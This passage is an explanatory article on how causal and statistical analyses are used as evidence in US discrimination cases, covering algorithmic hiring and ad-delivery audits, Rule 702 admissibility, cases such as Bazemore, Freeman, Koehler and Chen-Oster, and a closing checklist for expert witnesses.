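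The last result is odd because, without a photograph, a model can learn an applicant's sex only from what is on the page, mainly the name, and an effect through the name should count as indirect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the characteristic from details such as names and then used it. This effect may look direct because the researchers sorted variables with many values into broader groups, so anything that a particular name revealed beyond its group could be counted in the direct effect. Few men and women share a first name, which also makes the direct and indirect effects hard to separate statistically. Swapping the names and rerunning the résumés would give more convincing evidence on this point.

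The rarer patterns also need caution because Yu and colleagues ran many tests at the 95% confidence level, at which about one in 20 effects that are really zero will look significant. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, which is a good reason for employers to leave photographs out.

An employer could not rely on the study to defend its own software. The models date from 2023 to 2025, newer ones have replaced them, and a different prompt might change the scores. Yu and colleagues also decided for themselves that education and experience were legitimate factors, but an employer would have to prove that for the particular job.

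### Changing the rule instead of the applicant

To test a disparate impact claim, an investigator should change the practice and keep the applicants the same. Suppose hiring software selects 400 people from 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and gives extra points for an unbroken work history. The investigator runs the same 2,000 applications under two other rules, each of which also selects 400 people.

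| Rule | Men hired | Women hired | Gap | Hires who perform poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for unbroken work history | 250 | 150 | 10 points | 10% |
| No points for work history | 220 | 180 | 4 points | 16% |
| Points for total years worked | 215 | 185 | 3 points | 10% |

The second row is evidence of causation, because removing the points closes 6 points of the 10-point gap. The second rule would not be a good alternative, since the employer would hire more people who do badly. The third rule cuts the gap further without lowering performance, so a claimant could offer it as a less discriminatory alternative. New Haven lacked this kind of evidence in *Ricci*.

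The gaps in the table are easy to calculate, but the last column is not, because the employer knows how people performed only if it hired them. Under the third rule, at least 35 of the women would be people it had rejected. An expert would have to estimate their performance from similar employees or persuade the employer to try the new rule. The gap also depends on how the investigator removes a factor. If the software is retrained without work history, it may give more weight to something closely related, such as age at the last promotion, and much of the gap could return.

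In several of the cases that Chien and colleagues studied, the search for an alternative was part of the dispute or the settlement. Homeowners suing State Farm for allegedly subjecting Black customers' insurance claims to extra scrutiny asked whether an equally valid method would do less harm. Allstate denied charging minority customers unfairly high premiums but agreed to a new pricing formula. The Rashomon effect suggests that a less discriminatory model often exists, but according to Chien and colleagues, investigators have no efficient way to find it. They can train one model to reduce the gap between groups, which may make it less accurate, or search through many models with no guarantee of finding the best. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no alternative exists. When a search does find one, investigators need to test it on new applicants, because a model chosen for its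 small gap in one set of records may have a larger gap in another.

### Tests from outside: Meta's job advertisements

Investigators without access to a program can still test what it does. The campaign group Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook without targeting them by gender, then checked who saw them. Ads for mechanics went mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. KVIA reports similar results in six countries.

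These tests differ from a correspondence study because they changed the job and not the user's sex. They show that the mix of men and women in the audience Facebook chose depended on the job. They do not show whether the system used people's recorded sex, their past clicks, or something else.

Two equality bodies nevertheless found discrimination after complaints based on this work. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that on February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Meta's Irish company had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. According to KVIA, Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. The reasoning follows that of *Danfoss*, the case about hidden pay criteria.

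France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and gave Meta three months to act. The watchdog classified the practice as indirect discrimination, although those words would fit direct discrimination at least as well. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the decision. Neither body can fine a company that ignores its decision.

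In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Chien and colleagues explain, Meta had already agreed to compare the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who actually see it, and to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the two groups. Meta could also run an experiment that Global Witness cannot, by showing job ads to a random sample of eligible users and recording who responds. If far fewer women responded to the mechanic's job, Meta might use that result to justify its system. The result would not disprove causation, because a woman cannot respond to an ad that Facebook never shows her.

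## What must a causal analysis show before a court or regulator relies on it?

Even if a statistical analysis addresses the right legal question, it must meet three further requirements in a US court. First, the judge must find it reliable enough to admit as evidence. Second, it must be sufficient, together with any other evidence, for a reasonable jury to find for the claimant. Third, it must persuade whoever decides the facts. In the Harvard admissions case, the judge considered both experts' models defensible, but the model offered by Students for Fair Admissions did not persuade the judge that Harvard had intentionally discriminated.

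### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs the first hurdle. Since a 2023 amendment, its text has required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets four conditions:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

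Courts had already put this burden on the side offering the evidence, but the committee that drafted the amendment thought many judges were still leaving the second and fourth conditions to juries.

Judges assess reliability using factors from the Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer-reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether any standards control its use, and whether experts in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The evidence must also "fit" the case, meaning it must help answer a question the court has to decide.

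Causal graphs have a large peer-reviewed literature, but a court would be considering a graph that an expert drew for one employer and that nobody had reviewed before the lawsuit. The same is true of most regressions in discrimination cases, and courts often admit those.

An expert can test the graph against records, which can show that it wrongly leaves out an arrow but can't fully confirm it. The expert therefore also needs other support for the graph, such as testimony about what managers saw and when.

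An error rate is harder to give. For the invented employer, the estimated direct effect is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 14, but that interval accounts only for chance. If the graph wrongly omits experience, more records will narrow the interval around the wrong number. An expert can partly address this by reporting how much the estimate changes under other plausible graphs.

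Fit may be the most serious problem. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, warn that a method may be "inappropriate for the problem at hand" even if it is generally sound. An expert who reports the indirect effect of race in a disparate impact case makes this mistake, because the claim depends on the effect of the employer's practice. An explicit causal graph at least makes the mistake easier for a judge to notice.

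### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Software can now suggest a causal graph or audit a hiring program with little human help. A proposed Rule 707 would cover the output of such software when someone offers it as evidence without an expert to explain it. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes a draft that would require the judge to find that the output meets the conditions of Rule 702 whenever the same opinion from a witness would have to meet them. The draft exempts the output of basic scientific instruments.

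Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In June 2026, the committee that oversees federal court rules sent it back for revision and further study (Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The rule-makers scheduled a conference with technical experts for October 15, 2026 (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. A claimant with an automated audit would therefore be wise to find an expert who can defend it under Rule 702.

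### *Bazemore v. Friday*

No analysis includes everything that affects a decision. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court considered how much an expert may leave out. North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service had run separate branches for white and Black staff until 1965, and its Black employees said it still paid them less. In regressions, the average Black employee earned $331 less in 1974, and $395 less in 1975, than a white employee with the same job title, education and length of service.

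The court of appeals refused to accept the regressions as evidence of discrimination because they left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties. All nine Supreme Court justices joined an opinion by Justice William Brennan that rejected this reasoning. Leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less convincing, not inadmissible, although a regression could be so incomplete that it is irrelevant. Brennan also noted that the Extension Service had only asserted that many factors affected pay, without trying to show that accounting for them eliminated the gap.

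*Bazemore* protects a regression with a few gaps in it. It gives much less protection to an expert whose data are wrong.

### The errors in *EEOC v. Freeman*

Freeman, a company that runs exhibitions and conventions, checked job applicants' criminal records and, for some jobs, their credit histories. Most kinds of adverse record led to automatic rejection. The EEOC alleged that the criminal checks had a disparate impact on Black and male applicants, and the credit checks on Black applicants.

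In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Freeman* (2015), causation was unusually simple, because people who failed a background check generally lost the job for that reason. The EEOC mainly needed to count who had failed. Judge Gregory explained for the Fourth Circuit that the agency's expert, the psychologist Kevin Murphy, could not do this accurately.

Murphy's database had fewer than 2,014 background checks and left out half of Freeman's branch offices. It included only 19 applicants from after mid-October 2008, although Freeman ran more than 1,500 criminal checks and 300 credit checks in the following three years. Judge Steven Agee noted in a concurring opinion that all 19 had failed, though Murphy had coded one as passing. In the rest of the data, 3.5% failed the criminal check and 9.9% the credit check, so a representative sample of 19 would have included perhaps two or three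 failures.

The trial judge also looked at the records of 41 people for whom the EEOC wanted back pay. Of these records, 29 had at least one error or omission. Seven people were missing altogether, seven had no race recorded, five had the wrong sex, and nine appeared twice. Murphy said he had corrected such problems in a later report, but he had left some in place and added new ones.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude Murphy's evidence, and without it the EEOC lost before trial. The appeals court expressly declined to say whether the checks were discriminatory. A better causal model would not have saved the EEOC's case. Choosing records partly because the applicants failed distorts the failure rate, and if the choice also depends on race, it can create or hide a racial gap.

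### Why the court rejected the Infosys analysis

In *Koehler v. Infosys Technologies Limited, Inc.* (2026), four people alleged that Infosys, an Indian technology company with more than 20,000 US employees, discriminated against workers who were not South Asian. Their expert, the labour economist David Neumark, calculated that 89.39% of the company's US workforce was South Asian, compared with 11.45% of the relevant US industry's workforce. He concluded that chance could not explain the difference.

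On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the exclusion of his evidence. The court objected to how he had decided who was South Asian. It did not find that chance could explain the difference or that his arithmetic was wrong.

Infosys recorded employees' national origin but did not have the more detailed data Neumark needed, and it recorded no national origin for applicants. So he listed the surnames of employees from South Asian countries, kept those shared by at least two people, and removed 63 that he thought sounded clearly non-South Asian. He then counted anyone else with a surname still on the list as South Asian.

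He admitted that he had no experience of matching names and no expertise in recognising South Asian ones. The claimants argued that he only had to recognise Western names. Judge Amy St. Eve replied that a name can be both Western and South Asian, and gave D'Souza, Dave and Joseph as examples from his list. The claimants had also given the trial judge no evidence that the method had been tested, reviewed or generally accepted, or that its error rate had been measured, and the evidence they offered on appeal came too late.

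Mistakes in identifying South Asian employees by name probably could not have accounted for the whole disparity in the workforce. Even if one in five of the employees Neumark counted as South Asian were not, the South Asian share would still be about 72%, more than six times the industry figure. The claimants later argued that names had played only a small part in his analysis of employees, but they had not told the trial judge this in time. His analysis of applicants was weaker because it relied on names alone.

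Neumark could have tested the list by building it from half of the employees and checking it against the recorded origins of the other half. This test would still have been imperfect, because a South Asian employee may have been born in the United States. A contractor also held better data, in demographic records that Infosys had failed to hand over and that the claimants received by January 2017. A magistrate judge gave the claimants several chances to add the records to their arguments, but they did not ask to do so until late 2022, after the exclusion.

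Without Neumark's evidence, the claimants could not sue as a class, which they had to do to bring a pattern-or-practice claim like the one in *Teamsters*. Their disparate impact claims failed for lack of statistics. Even if the judge had admitted the evidence, the claimants would have had to do more than rule out chance, because a comparison with the whole industry does not show who applied to Infosys or which of its practices produced the disparity.

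### Two admissible models of pay at Goldman Sachs

A court can admit models from two experts who disagree sharply about a causal question. Women at Goldman Sachs alleged that the bank's systems for reviewing, ranking and promoting staff discriminated against them. Their expert, Henry Farber of Princeton, found gaps in pay and promotion using regressions that left out "production variables", which measure each employee's productivity. He suspected that these measures reflected bias because the bank controlled who got which assignments. The bank's expert, Kathryn Shaw of Stanford, included them because productivity is an obvious reason to pay someone more.

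In *Chen-Oster v. Goldman, Sachs & Co.* (2022), Judge Torres left this problem of tainted variables to the jury. Both experts had given reasons for their choice. Citing *Bazemore*, the judge held that a reasonable decision to include or exclude a variable affects how much weight the evidence deserves. The judge likewise allowed Farber to analyse three divisions of the bank together and Shaw to analyse them separately.

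Some parts of both reports did not survive:

- Farber could not testify about employee reviews from 2002 to 2004, because there were none for 2002 and only 17 from two of the divisions in the next two years.
- Shaw could not break the figures down by business unit, since some units had as few as two person-years of data. A real gap would not be statistically significant in so small a group.
- Shaw could not drop the highest earners, who were almost all men. Removing them from a study of whether men earn more takes away part of what the study is meant to measure.
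- Shaw could not study each stage of promotion to managing director separately. The judge treated the process as one practice, partly because only 204 women had won promotion in 16 years.

Farber could say that the remaining pay gap was based on gender but could not call it "sex discrimination", because that was a conclusion for the jury. An expert whose software labels a direct effect "disparate treatment" would probably have to drop the label too.

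The bank settled the case for $215 million in 2023, so no jury chose between the models. The ruling came before the amendment to Rule 702, and Torres quoted an older comment that excluding an expert is "the exception rather than the rule". Under the new wording, employers can argue more strongly that a judge should examine such choices before a jury hears about them. But *Bazemore* is still good law, and a well-explained choice of variables should usually survive a challenge.

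### When admissible evidence is not enough

An admissible analysis may still not be enough to prove a claim. The invented employer's overall gap of 19 points is relevant and easy to calculate, but a claimant who challenges the preference for certificates has to connect part of the gap to that preference. In an ordinary but-for claim, a rejected applicant with a certificate would also need more evidence than hiring rates, which only place the probability of but-for causation between 17% and 83%.

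The Seventh Circuit usually requires statistical evidence for a disparate impact claim and, as *Koehler* notes, has rejected a sample of 10 as too small. In the Second Circuit, a gap significant at the 5% level can be enough for a prima facie case.

That 5% is how often chance would produce so large a gap if there were no real difference. Torres misread it as the probability that a gap is due to chance. Suppose 10 of 100 employers discriminate and all 10 show a significant gap. About 5% of the other 90, or four or five employers, will also show one by chance, so nearly a third of the significant gaps will be due to chance.

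The ruling also treated chance as the only alternative to gender, although an omitted variable could produce a significant gap too.

To win at trial, the claimant must persuade the judge or jury on the balance of probabilities. Brennan stressed in *Bazemore* that this does not require scientific certainty. An expert may therefore correctly call a result inconclusive by a journal's standards, even when a court that also has emails and witnesses finds discrimination more likely than not.

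### The judges' reference manual

Federal judges often consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* in such disputes. The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies released the fourth edition on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Its chapter on regression is by Daniel Rubinfeld and David Card, the economist who testified for Harvard.

In their chapter on statistics, Kaye and Stern expect that well-designed studies will generally be admissible and that most disputes will be about weight or sufficiency. They regard randomised experiments as the most secure evidence of causation, but most studies in court are observational, meaning the researcher did not decide who was exposed to the supposed cause.

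They consider an observational study good evidence when other studies with different designs find the same association, the association persists after the researchers deal with confounders, and the causal explanation is more plausible than the alternatives. One of their examples is the old belief that fumes from tarred roads caused lung cancer, which arose because many patients lived near such roads. Epidemiologists found similar rates of the disease in people who had and had not breathed the fumes.

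The first condition is hard to meet in a discrimination case because nobody else is likely to have studied the same employer. A claimant might still combine a regression on past decisions with an experiment on the employer's software. If both pointed to the same effect, a single flaw in the records would be a less convincing explanation for it.

Kaye and Stern say there is "no mechanical procedure" for resolving disagreements between experts, and think that judging causation usually takes more than statistics. They suggest asking experts which other analyses they tried and what those showed. They also mention proposals for experts to register their plans before collecting data. An expert could similarly give the other side a causal graph before looking at who was hired.

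### How strong would an omitted factor have to be?

The other side can always name something the expert left out. Kaye and Stern note that statistics can help show how strong an unknown confounder would need to be to undermine a causal conclusion. Analysts call this sensitivity analysis.

A 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues responded to some sceptics who had suggested that an unknown trait made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. If smokers get the disease nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking does not cause it, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

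Among applicants with certificates, the invented employer hired 50% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B. Suppose that two-thirds of these A applicants and one-third of these B applicants had long experience, which the records did not show. If the employer ignored group and hired 60% of the applicants with long experience and 30% of those without it, the hiring rates would still be 50% and 40%. Long experience would therefore be enough to explain the whole gap, because it is twice as common among the A applicants and doubles an applicant's chance of being hired.

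Among applicants without certificates, 20% of A applicants and 10% of B applicants got jobs, so the omitted factor would have to be stronger to explain the gap. It would be strong enough if, for example, three-quarters of these A applicants and one-quarter of these B applicants had it, and it raised the chance of getting a job from 5% to 25%.

The certificate can serve as a benchmark for omitted factors. It is twice as common in A, and it multiplies an applicant's chances by 2.5 in A and by 4 in B. An omitted factor that was twice as common in A and quadrupled everyone's chances could make A's hiring rate at most 1.6 times B's. That could fully explain the gap among certificate holders, where the ratio is 1.25, but not the gap among the others, where it is 2. If the employer's managers all agree that nothing matters more to them than the certificate, an unrecorded factor is unlikely to fully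 explain the second gap.

This would be a good reply to an employer that, like the one in *Bazemore*, merely lists things the regression left out. But it deals only with omitted confounders, so it can't show whether a supervisor's rating is tainted or whether the records are accurate.

### What regulators can get hold of

Regulators do not have to satisfy Rule 702 to open an investigation or negotiate a settlement, but they have to find the evidence first. Chien and colleagues reviewed 15 US actions over algorithms, including private lawsuits, complaints to regulators and agency enforcement. Several ended in settlements, so they show what investigators asked for more clearly than what a court would have accepted.

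Agencies can order companies to produce data, but Chien and colleagues found that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, either deliberately or because their documentation is poor. People may not know that an algorithm made the decision about them. An investigator who wants to rerun a decision also needs the version of the program that made it. If the company has replaced that version, the investigator may have to reconstruct it from fragments of code and old logs.

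One company's scores often feed into another company's program. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, partly because its scores relied on credit histories. They alleged that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, even though a voucher guarantees the landlord rent. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its scoring. An analyst in such a case has to decide whether to test the effect of removing credit history from the tenant score or of correcting the credit score itself. SafeRent controlled only the tenant score, so removing credit history from it is the better test of SafeRent's responsibility.

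Mandatory reporting can help. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to report data on their applicants, and borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited a regulator's research based on those data. But the public data omit credit scores, so they can show a racial gap but not how much of it credit scores explain.

US credit law generally stops lenders from asking about race, except in mortgage applications. When Allstate settled a claim about insurance prices, it had no record of its policyholders' race to use in notifying the people affected. Investigators often estimate race instead, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. Meta's settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements uses a version of this method.

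Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the rest to group A. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 4 in every 10,000 members of A but only 1 in every 10,000 members of B. The odds that this person belongs to B fall from 60:40 to 60:160, a probability of 27%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to neighbourhood.

Mistakes in these estimates can shrink or widen the measured gap. If the method put one in five of the invented employer's applicants in the wrong group at random, the measured gap would be 11.4 points instead of 19. In practice, the mistakes are not random, because members of B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods are more likely to be counted as A. If they are also richer than other members of B and get more loans, leaving them out lowers the measured loan rate for B, and the analyst may overstate the gap.

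Experts can still use name matching after *Koehler*. When the claimants argued on appeal that the technique was reliable, the court replied "Maybe so". An expert who used a published method with a measured error rate, and who had used it before, would avoid the two defects the court identified. The expert would still need to show how the errors affect the gap in dispute.

Chien and colleagues also report that there are too few validated methods and worked examples for causal measures of disparate impact that could withstand legal scrutiny. Until there are more, each expert will have to justify the method almost from scratch.

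### A checklist

An expert preparing a causal analysis could work through these steps in order, because a mistake in an early step can make the later ones useless.

1. Legal claim. Write down what the claimant has to prove. A disparate treatment claim usually calls for a change in how the employer perceives a person's race or sex, and a disparate impact claim for a change in a named practice.
2. Cause and timing. Give the date when the employer first perceived the characteristic or adopted the practice. Treat anything that the employer decided afterwards as possibly tainted.
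3. Population. Include everyone the employer could have chosen during the relevant period, and give a reason for each exclusion. Murphy never explained why he left out 21 of Freeman's 39 locations when he studied criminal checks.
4. Graph. Draw the variables and arrows before looking at the outcomes. Cite evidence, such as a hiring manual or a manager's testimony, for each arrow or missing arrow that could change the answer.
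5. Controls. Label each control variable as a confounder or a mediator, and say whether the employer could have influenced it. Where the two sides disagree, report the result with and without it.
6. Data. Check a random sample of entries against the original files and report how many are wrong. If race or sex is an estimate, report the error rate for each group.
7. Estimate and uncertainty. Give the result in people as well as percentages. For the invented employer, the direct effect of 10 points is about 100 jobs for B applicants, with an interval of roughly 60 to 140.
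8. Omitted factors. Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to remove the effect, and compare it with the strongest factor in the records.
9. Disclosure. Give the other side the data, the code and every model tried, including any that favoured the opponent. Leave it to the court to decide whether the effect is discrimination.
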